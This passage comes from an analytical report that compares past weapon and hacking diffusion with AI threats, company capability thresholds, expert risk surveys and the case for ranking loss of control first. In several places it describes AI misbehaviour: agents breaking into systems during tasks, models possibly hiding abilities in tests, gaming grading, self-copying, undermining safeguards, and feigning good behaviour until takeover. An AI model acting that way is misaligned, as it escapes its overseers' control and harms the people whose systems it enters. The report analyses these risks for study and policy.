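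Her explanation rests largely on tacit knowledge, some of which passes between people only through direct contact and some only through years of working together. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) retell several of her examples in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book. The United States and the Soviet Union both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved biological weapons work to new sites or new teams. Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble when it moved its operations out of Tokyo. A controversial influenza study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, although the resulting article filled only eight pages.

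Soviet secrecy made the problem worse by preventing scientists from sharing what they had learned. Some falsified results to avoid punishment for slow progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). American scientists could consult colleagues much more freely, but poor coordination and low priority held their programme back. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a study of a former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

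These barriers did not stop the Soviet Union, which produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. Poor organisation and missing know-how seem to have raised the cost and slowed the work, but a superpower could tolerate that for decades. A small group, such as a cult, might run out of money, members or luck before it succeeded.

Outsiders knew very little about the Soviet biological weapons programme until a scientist defected in 1989. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk was a clue. American intelligence attributed it to an accidental release from a weapons facility, but experts disputed this for years. The programme's capacity for harm grew enormously while visible harm remained small, so counting attacks would not have revealed the danger.

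### Cheaper DNA and the missing attacks

Biological tools have improved much faster since then. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a factor of roughly 180,000. It fell especially fast after 2007, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. The price of making DNA to order also fell, but by much less.

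Attacks did not increase to match. After Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). In 2008 an American commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one (Adalja, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, 2015). None of these predictions came true. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) argues that the world has apparently never even come close to biological warfare, and that one good reason is the substantial resources and expertise it requires.

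The record is reassuring if cheaper tools do not make the step that stops people any easier. In a 2024 interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new technologies, including AI, do not overcome the knowledge barrier, because they create problems that require new kinds of expertise. Most suppliers of made-to-order DNA also screen customers' requests, so a lower price does not let everyone buy everything.

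Others are less confident that the barrier will last. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable on the book, asked whether its argument would still hold for CRISPR, a gene-editing method that made precise changes to DNA much easier. The answer depends on how much practical knowledge each new tool requires, and a tool may remove the need for one skill but create a need for another. Cheaper DNA could affect attacks later if the knowledge barrier weakens, even if it has had no effect so far.

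The small number of attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack was 1 per cent a year, and cheaper tools tripled it. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 90 to 74 per cent, so the increase would probably go unnoticed. Thirty years without an attack do rule out a very high risk. If the risk had been 20 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding an attack for that long would have been about one in 800. But at 3 per cent a year, it would still have been 40 per cent.

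The best-known biological attack of the period, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, did not depend on cheaper tools. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training and equipment that others lack. That would fit the view that expertise is the main barrier, but it would also mean that the barrier gives no protection against experts.

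### Leaked hacking tools

Harm from hacking has jumped within weeks because existing tools reached new users. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the American National Security Agency. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

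Four weeks after the leak, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to turn patients away. A security researcher found a way to halt it within hours, without which it might have spread much further. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

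NotPetya followed at the end of June. It first struck organisations in Ukraine, then spread to multinational companies. The American government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, and the United States and Britain attributed the attack to the Russian military. NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

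The capability did not improve between March and June 2017. Its original owner had it before the leak and had apparently used it quietly for spying. The leak made it available to people with different aims, and two outbreaks followed within eleven weeks. Extrapolating the trend in technical hacking skill would not have predicted either outbreak. Knowing about the leak would have helped more, though the date and scale of the outbreaks would still have been hard to guess.

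The outbreaks also show that a patch does little until people install it. The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did. A careful organisation had time to install it before either attack, but many failed to do so, even after WannaCry made news worldwide.

Theft of a leading AI model would resemble the leak in that new users would gain a capability without any advance in the technology. But the damage might last longer, because a stolen model could keep finding new flaws, while EternalBlue became less useful as people patched the one flaw it exploited.

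### Dynamite, rifles and drones

Technologies that companies sold openly could spread without a leak. In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin studies how violent groups come to use such technologies. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which states control expensive and secret technologies such as nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which ordinary people can buy a technology and experiment with it. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin (2020) argues that the present resembles the late nineteenth century, the age of high explosives and early radio, more than the nuclear age.

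Alfred Nobel developed dynamite in the 1860s for work such as mining. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, so terrorists used it in small bombs before armies did. Competitors copied it, producing as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railways needed, according to Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*.

*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings Cronin counted took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This suggests that attacks followed supply, but distance alone cannot prove it, because factories and radical movements may both have clustered in industrial regions. Better evidence is that bombings became less common in Europe after governments regulated explosives, but continued in the United States, which did not regulate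 them, until the country dealt with the social conditions behind the attacks.

The Soviet Union adopted the AK-47 rifle in 1948 and at first kept it secret even from allies, withholding it from North Korea during the Korean War. After 1956 the Soviet government shared it widely, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and elsewhere began to make it. The rifle spread because of a change in policy, years after its design was finished. Rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin cautions that the rifle is not the only reason for this increase. The collapse of colonial empires in the same decades is another obvious explanation.

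Small drones are the clearest recent case. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used a drone in an attack in the previous five years. Fifty-eight did so for the first time in 2025. Many groups use adapted commercial models.

In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The capability of drones did not grow at that rate. Armed groups learned from one another that the weapon worked, and by 2025 almost all the major ones were thought to be using it. The technology had been available for a long time before attempts rose steeply. The size of the rise is uncertain, since Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 attacks in 2025, more than twice ACLED's figure.

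A popular new weapon does not necessarily increase total harm. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that global deaths from terrorism fell in 2025, although jihadist groups in West Africa were using drones frequently. Groups may use a new weapon in place of an old one, and the course of a few wars can affect total harm more than any change in equipment.

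Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable on Cronin's book, was less persuaded by its general theory. She argues that the low cost and ease of use that attract violent groups also make a technology useful to everyone else, so rules against violent use can obstruct other uses. She adds that the theory treats states mainly as protectors, although they also misuse new technology. The 2017 outbreaks support her second point, since governments attributed both to other states.

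### How far the cases apply to AI

The table compares the cases. Its last column gives the most likely main cause, although most of the changes had several.

| Technology | Growth in capability | Growth in harm | Main cause of any jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Thousands of years of earlier progress in one step | Two attacks in 1945, none in war since | New physics and a huge industrial project |
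| Soviet biological weapons | Slow and costly, over decades | Little visible harm | No jump in recorded harm |
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons | Failure in biology, partial success in chemistry | No known harm from biology, 20 deaths from sarin | Persistence after repeated failures |
| DNA sequencing and synthesis | Very large fall in costs | No matching rise in attacks | No jump in recorded harm |
| Leaked hacking tools | Almost none at the time | Two global outbreaks within eleven weeks | Publication of secret tools |
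| Dynamite | A safer and stronger explosive, then many copies | Hundreds of bombings over decades | Mass production and open sale |
| Small drones | Gradual improvement for civilian buyers | In Colombia, from 1 recorded attack to 149 in two years | Armed groups adopting commercial products |

Nuclear weapons are the only one of these cases in which a jump in the technology clearly caused the jump in harm. For leaked hacking tools, dynamite and drones, the number of people able or willing to use the technology mattered more. This supports treating exposure as a separate influence on harm rather than predicting harm from capability alone.

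Seven cases are too few to show how often each pattern occurs, and they are not a fair sample. Dynamite and the AK-47 are famous because they spread to violent groups. Avant wondered why Cronin had chosen those two innovations rather than others, such as different small arms. A proper test would also include cheap, portable products that violent groups could have used but didn't. Without them, researchers will tend to overestimate how reliably open sale leads to violence.

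Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction. Nobody outside government knows how many plots failed early or how many hacking tools states still hold. According to Bleek, Aum's programme and the 2001 letters are the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. One undiscovered programme would increase that number by half. Danzig and colleagues warn that their detailed study of Aum has gaps even though its former leaders helped, and that assessing the programme at the time would have been much harder.

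The most important difference is that AI can supply expertise as well as tools. A person who bought dynamite or a DNA sequencer still had to learn how to use it or find someone who knew. Aum's leaders could not recruit more skilled people without risking exposure. Someone who consults an AI model does not have to recruit anybody, which weakens the trade-off between secrecy and skill, especially if the model is open-weight and no company monitors its use.

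How much this weakens the old barriers depends on which kind of expertise was missing. A model can explain a procedure, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether novices completed the main tasks. Aum's other problem was that its leaders misjudged their programmes and silenced dissent, and better advice would not have helped much if they had ignored it. AI may therefore make up for missing knowledge well before it makes up for missing practice or poor management.

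AI also combines features of Cronin's two kinds of innovation. Few organisations have the money and computing power to train a leading model, just as few countries had the resources to build the first nuclear weapons. But someone who stole a bomb design still needed factories and materials to build the bomb, whereas someone who steals a trained model needs only enough computers to run it, because the developer has already done the expensive training.

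## The order in which threats arrive

A government or company that cannot prepare for every AI threat at once has to choose where to start. It could start with the threat that will arrive soonest, the one most likely to arrive, the one that would do the most damage, or the one that would give the least warning. The table shows four made-up threats, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Threat | Most likely year, if it comes | Chance by 2035 | Harm if it comes | Months of warning |
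|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2027 | 30% | 10 | 12 |
| Q | 2029 | 90% | 1 | 24 |
| R | 2032 | 5% | 1,000 | 6 |
| S | 2030 | 20% | 50 | 0 |

P arrives first, Q is the most probable, R is the most severe and S comes with the least warning. Multiplying probability by harm gives 50 for R, 10 for S, 3 for P and 0.9 for Q, the reverse of their order by probability.

When to begin work on a threat depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the threat arrives. If preparing for R takes six years and preparing for P takes six months, work on R has to start in early 2026 and work on P about six months later, even though P arrives five years sooner. S gives no warning, so any preparation for it has to be complete before there is a sign that it is needed.

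### What each view of scaling predicts

If every harm followed exactly the same curve, all threats would grow together and there would be no order of arrival to predict. In a looser, more realistic version of this view, each threat becomes possible at its own point on one scale of general capability. Faster progress would then shorten the gaps between threats without changing their order, and a single index would show which threat is next and roughly how far off it is.

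If each threat has its own threshold, the order in which they arrive depends on how quickly each ability improves. A company that trains its models heavily on computer security could make hacking a threat sooner without doing the same for biology. Each threat would also need its own test. If loss of control has a late, sharp threshold, it would be the last threat to arrive but the most severe, and it may also come with the least warning.

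Uncertainty about the thresholds can make any order by date unreliable. Suppose the best model scores 150 on an index that rises 14 points a year. Evaluators' best guess is that a dangerous hacking ability appears at 160 and a dangerous biological one at 167, six months later. They are unsure of both, with standard deviations of 6 points for hacking and 8 for biology. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the gap is

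$$\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$$

The expected gap of 7 points is smaller than that, and there is a 24 per cent chance that biology comes first. If the index rose faster, at 28 points a year, the expected gap would shrink to three months, but the chance that biology comes first would still be 24 per cent.

Shared errors make the predicted order more reliable. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.75, for example because the evaluators had misjudged general capability as a whole, the chance that biology comes first would drop to about 9 per cent. So if one common ability drives both threats, evaluators can be fairly sure of the order even if they are quite wrong about the dates. If the thresholds are separate, they can't be sure of the order either, and it makes more sense to prepare for both threats at once than one after the other.

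### How companies define their thresholds

The dates on which companies say their models crossed a threshold are the closest thing to a public record of the order in which threats have arrived so far. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The table paraphrases that framework, Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and Anthropic's from April 2026, using wording collected by Anterola and colleagues.

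| Company and level | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | Attacks many well-protected systems without guidance | Equals a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
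| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Anthropic | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper level: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | None | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as without AI, plausibly because of AI |

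These thresholds differ in type, in the baseline they use, and in what they count as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's frontier AI law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the law but not under OpenAI's definition.

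The standard of evidence varies too. Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. It now requires a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the risk. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower biological threshold. It added that "many models already" provide significant help if the upper threshold is read literally. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and expected to revise the wording, so whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how the company interprets its own definition.

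A *risk threshold* avoids some of these problems by stating how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Suppose the limit is one percentage point a year, and a model would add three points if anyone could use it but 0.2 points if only vetted users could. The company could then stay within the limit by releasing the model only to vetted users. A capability threshold would treat the two kinds of release alike. A common unit of risk would also make it possible to rank a biological threat against a cyber one, which the levels High and Critical do not allow.

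But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The sequence so far

The table gives the main dates on which OpenAI and Anthropic said that a threshold had been met or that they could not rule it out.

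| Date | Company | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biological, lower level | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Treated as met, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber, High | Treated as met |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Met |
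| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Met, based on expected progress |

The order is biology, then hacking, then AI research, but it is uncertain. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own lower biological threshold, six months after Anthropic had taken precautions for an older model. The date for AI research is also disputable. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the announcement about AI research, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. If so, AI research came second,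 before OpenAI's Critical finding in hacking.

Real harm has appeared in a different order. Fraud with fake audio and video was already common by 2025. In mid-2026, AI agents broke into real systems while pursuing their assigned tasks, mostly with minor effects, and from September British authorities saw a marked rise in AI-assisted hacking. No publicly known mass-casualty biological attack has depended on AI, although biology was the first area in which companies took precautions.

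When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, it noted that Astra had not been involved in the hack of Hugging Face. The hack came from other models, and it happened before the finding that was supposed to signal the most dangerous hacking ability.

### Why the two orders differ

Part of the explanation is that companies choose what to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if evaluators can measure it and it could plausibly cause harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as new if people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. Much ordinary fraud fails that test, and its losses build up gradually. The first harms to appear are often increases in existing harms, so a list designed to cover new catastrophes will tend to omit them.

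Loss of control is missing from the sequence for a related reason. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, but it puts four other things a model might do in a separate group of "research categories" that have no High or Critical level: act alone for long periods, copy itself to survive, hide its abilities during tests and undermine safeguards. A model could improve at all four without crossing a published threshold, so the lack of a declared crossing is not evidence that loss of control is further away than hacking.

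The evidence also differs between biology and hacking. AI systems' knowledge of biology far exceeded the practical help they gave in the laboratory, whereas they can carry out much of a cyberattack themselves. A company that takes precautions when test scores rise will therefore act long before any biological harm, if any ever occurs, but perhaps only just before harm from hacking.

Acting that early can still be sensible. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, $D$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile if

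$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

When a company adopts safeguards depends on how severe a threat is as well as how probable. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million. If they would prevent $100 billion of harm from a biological attack, the company should act once the probability $p$ exceeds 0.1 per cent. If they would prevent $1 billion of fraud, it should wait until $p$ exceeds 10 per cent. The company might therefore act on the biological threat years earlier, even if it thought fraud much more likely.

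Precautions can, however, cause long delays and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run on 18 August. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also said that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which suggests that the existing thresholds had not covered all the risks of developing and testing such a model internally.

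### A ladder of cyber triggers

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. For hacking, they suggest three: carrying out long attacks with some assistance, finding unknown software flaws alone, and breaking into well-protected targets from start to finish. Reaching each threshold would trigger stronger safeguards. The thresholds need to be separate because these abilities improve at different rates. For example, one system of coordinated agents had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That meets the second threshold for open-source targets, but it isn't evidence about whether the system can carry out a complete intrusion.

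Under the lowest threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues, a model triggers safeguards if it completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, at a rate distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and a limit of 100 million tokens. The limit matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The proposal uses a yes-or-no trigger because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because a specific success rate, such as 5 per cent, would be harder to defend.

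The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger the rule. But with the exact interval they chose, the lower end exceeds zero whenever at least one run succeeds. One success in ten gives a lower limit of about 0.25 per cent. Whether a model triggers the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that truly succeeds 5 per cent of the time would trigger it 40 per cent of the time in a test of 10 runs and 92 per cent of the time in a test of 50. Requiring a lower limit above 5 per cent would solve this, since a model would then need three successes in ten, but it would bring back the arbitrary number that the researchers wanted to avoid.

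The proposed common rule would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview first completed the range. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and applied the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic had no cyber threshold and restricted Mythos Preview by choice, and a competitor might have chosen differently.

A shared rule would still need someone to enforce it. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own published policy, but not for falling below a standard shared by others. The lowest rung also no longer distinguishes leading models from one another, because by summer the best ones could complete almost the whole range. It is still useful for cheaper and open models, which are still approaching it.

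### Why there is no biological trigger yet

For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set any trigger. A good indicator would leave room for scores to rise, have support from several organisations, and cover the whole path from plan to harm. The Last Ones came close to meeting these criteria for hacking, at least until models began to master it, but no biological test comes close. Written tests cover only part of the path, and the trials that cover more of it belong to one company, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

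Results from those trials have not risen steadily either. Anthropic measured a 1.82-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for Opus 4.5, just below the 2-fold level it had set in advance as a signal. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so the pattern could be due to chance. A model might also have given less help if it recognised the trial as a test.

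A deeper difficulty is that nobody can check a biological estimate against experience. If researchers misjudge how often phishing succeeds, they can correct the error using records of real attacks. Successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm they would do all depend on expert judgement.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a trigger should eventually look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. The trigger would fire if the overall uplift passed a set level, perhaps twofold, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios. Read literally, this means that passing the level in one scenario in ten would be enough, which is quite cautious. The uplift would have to come from the practical stages that currently limit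 success, because further gains in knowledge alone might change little.

For AI research, they propose a trigger of progress five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's threshold is progress twice as fast as the trend, averaged over a year. Both amount to 12 extra months of progress, since the first adds four months' worth per month for three months and the second adds one month's worth per month for twelve. Claude Mythos Preview was well short of that. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen by 43.6 points a year since Claude Opus 4.5, 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4.

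The equivalence holds only at those exact speeds. A company that progressed at four times the trend rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without meeting the common trigger. A rule based on accumulated extra progress would catch that case. It would also suit the purpose better, because how far defenders fall behind depends on the total progress models have made.

### What experts expect

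Many rankings rely on expert judgement because there is so little direct evidence about the most severe threats. The largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers, a procedure called the Delphi method. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years.

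The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations took no further measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
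| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are almost equal and the intervals overlap, so the order within this group means little. The ranking also depends on the measure. AI systems pursuing the wrong aims had about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, higher than false information, but were not among the top five by average severity. When the researchers asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27 per cent.

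The categories do not match the threats that companies track. Biological weapons and hacking share one category, so the study cannot show which of them experts expect first. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm by people and by the systems themselves. Ordinary crime could also count as a catastrophe if experts counted accumulated losses. Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figure for added cyber harm, $67.9 billion a year, would add up to more than $100 billion in two years.

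Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes. The change in the experts' answers when they imagined practical, cost-effective precautions may be more useful. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 21 to 12 per cent for both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and from about 17 to 9 per cent for misaligned AI. By these estimates, precautions would nearly halve each risk but hardly change their order.

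For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. These yearly risks amount to about 3 and 14 per cent over ten years. With compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on closed models, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent a year.

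Most of those experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests in early 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. An error of five years or more is much larger than the gaps between the thresholds that companies have declared, so it is a strong reason to distrust any expert ranking of threats by date. It does not necessarily discredit their views on what would follow, because forecasting a test score and judging its consequences take different knowledge.

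*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions don't cover when it will occur or whether it is the most urgent threat, but if an attack happened in one of the predicted ways, investigators would know which decisions to examine first.

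Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, puts loss of control much sooner than most of these rankings do. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He is one expert and gave no figure, but if he is right, loss of control could arrive before a large biological attack and would not be last in any of the four orderings.

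### Whether to put loss of control first

The case for putting loss of control first rests mainly on its severity and on how little warning it might give. People could recover from most cyberattacks and even from a terrible epidemic, but by definition not from a permanent loss of control. A capable system with the wrong aims might also behave well until it could succeed, so clear evidence could come too late. Such a system could also disable protections against every other threat. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods could defeat the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks.

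Sceptics can reply that this argument is too hard to refute. It treats bad behaviour as a warning and good behaviour as a possible disguise, so no observation could lower the estimated risk. That is a fair criticism of some versions of the argument, but some evidence could count against the threat. If evaluators kept finding bad aims that researchers had planted in models, even as the models improved, loss of control would deserve a lower rank.

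The case for putting misuse first doesn't depend on a theory of what AI systems will want, because criminals and terrorists already exist. The evidence is also more direct, and some of the remedies, such as repairing software and screening DNA orders, are well understood. Time is also short because a dangerous ability in a closed model may appear in a freely downloadable one within months.

Misuse also includes harms that don't involve the most extreme weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and that a major attack involving AI could provoke the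 heavy-handed regulation that companies want to avoid. If so, a moderately severe harm that arrives early could shape how governments respond to later ones.

Comparing expected deaths does not settle the dispute. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe that kills a million people, and a programme of work would halve that chance. The programme would save 50,000 lives on average. If loss of control would kill all 8 billion people, a rival programme would save as many by lowering its probability by one in 160,000. Supporters see this as a decisive reason to work on loss of control. Critics can point out that nobody could detect such a small change, so the calculation would favour almost any project whose backers believed it helped a little. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone knows how to make a takeover less likely than about how bad it would be.

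In practice the early steps overlap. OpenAI's measures of August 2026, which included isolating models from the internet and monitoring their actions for unauthorised access, guard against an agent that exceeds its instructions and make it harder for an intruder to exploit the same systems. The priorities diverge when a company decides whether to release its most capable model. Keeping it internal nearly eliminates misuse by outsiders, but a misaligned model would still be working on the company's computers, possibly helping to build its successor.
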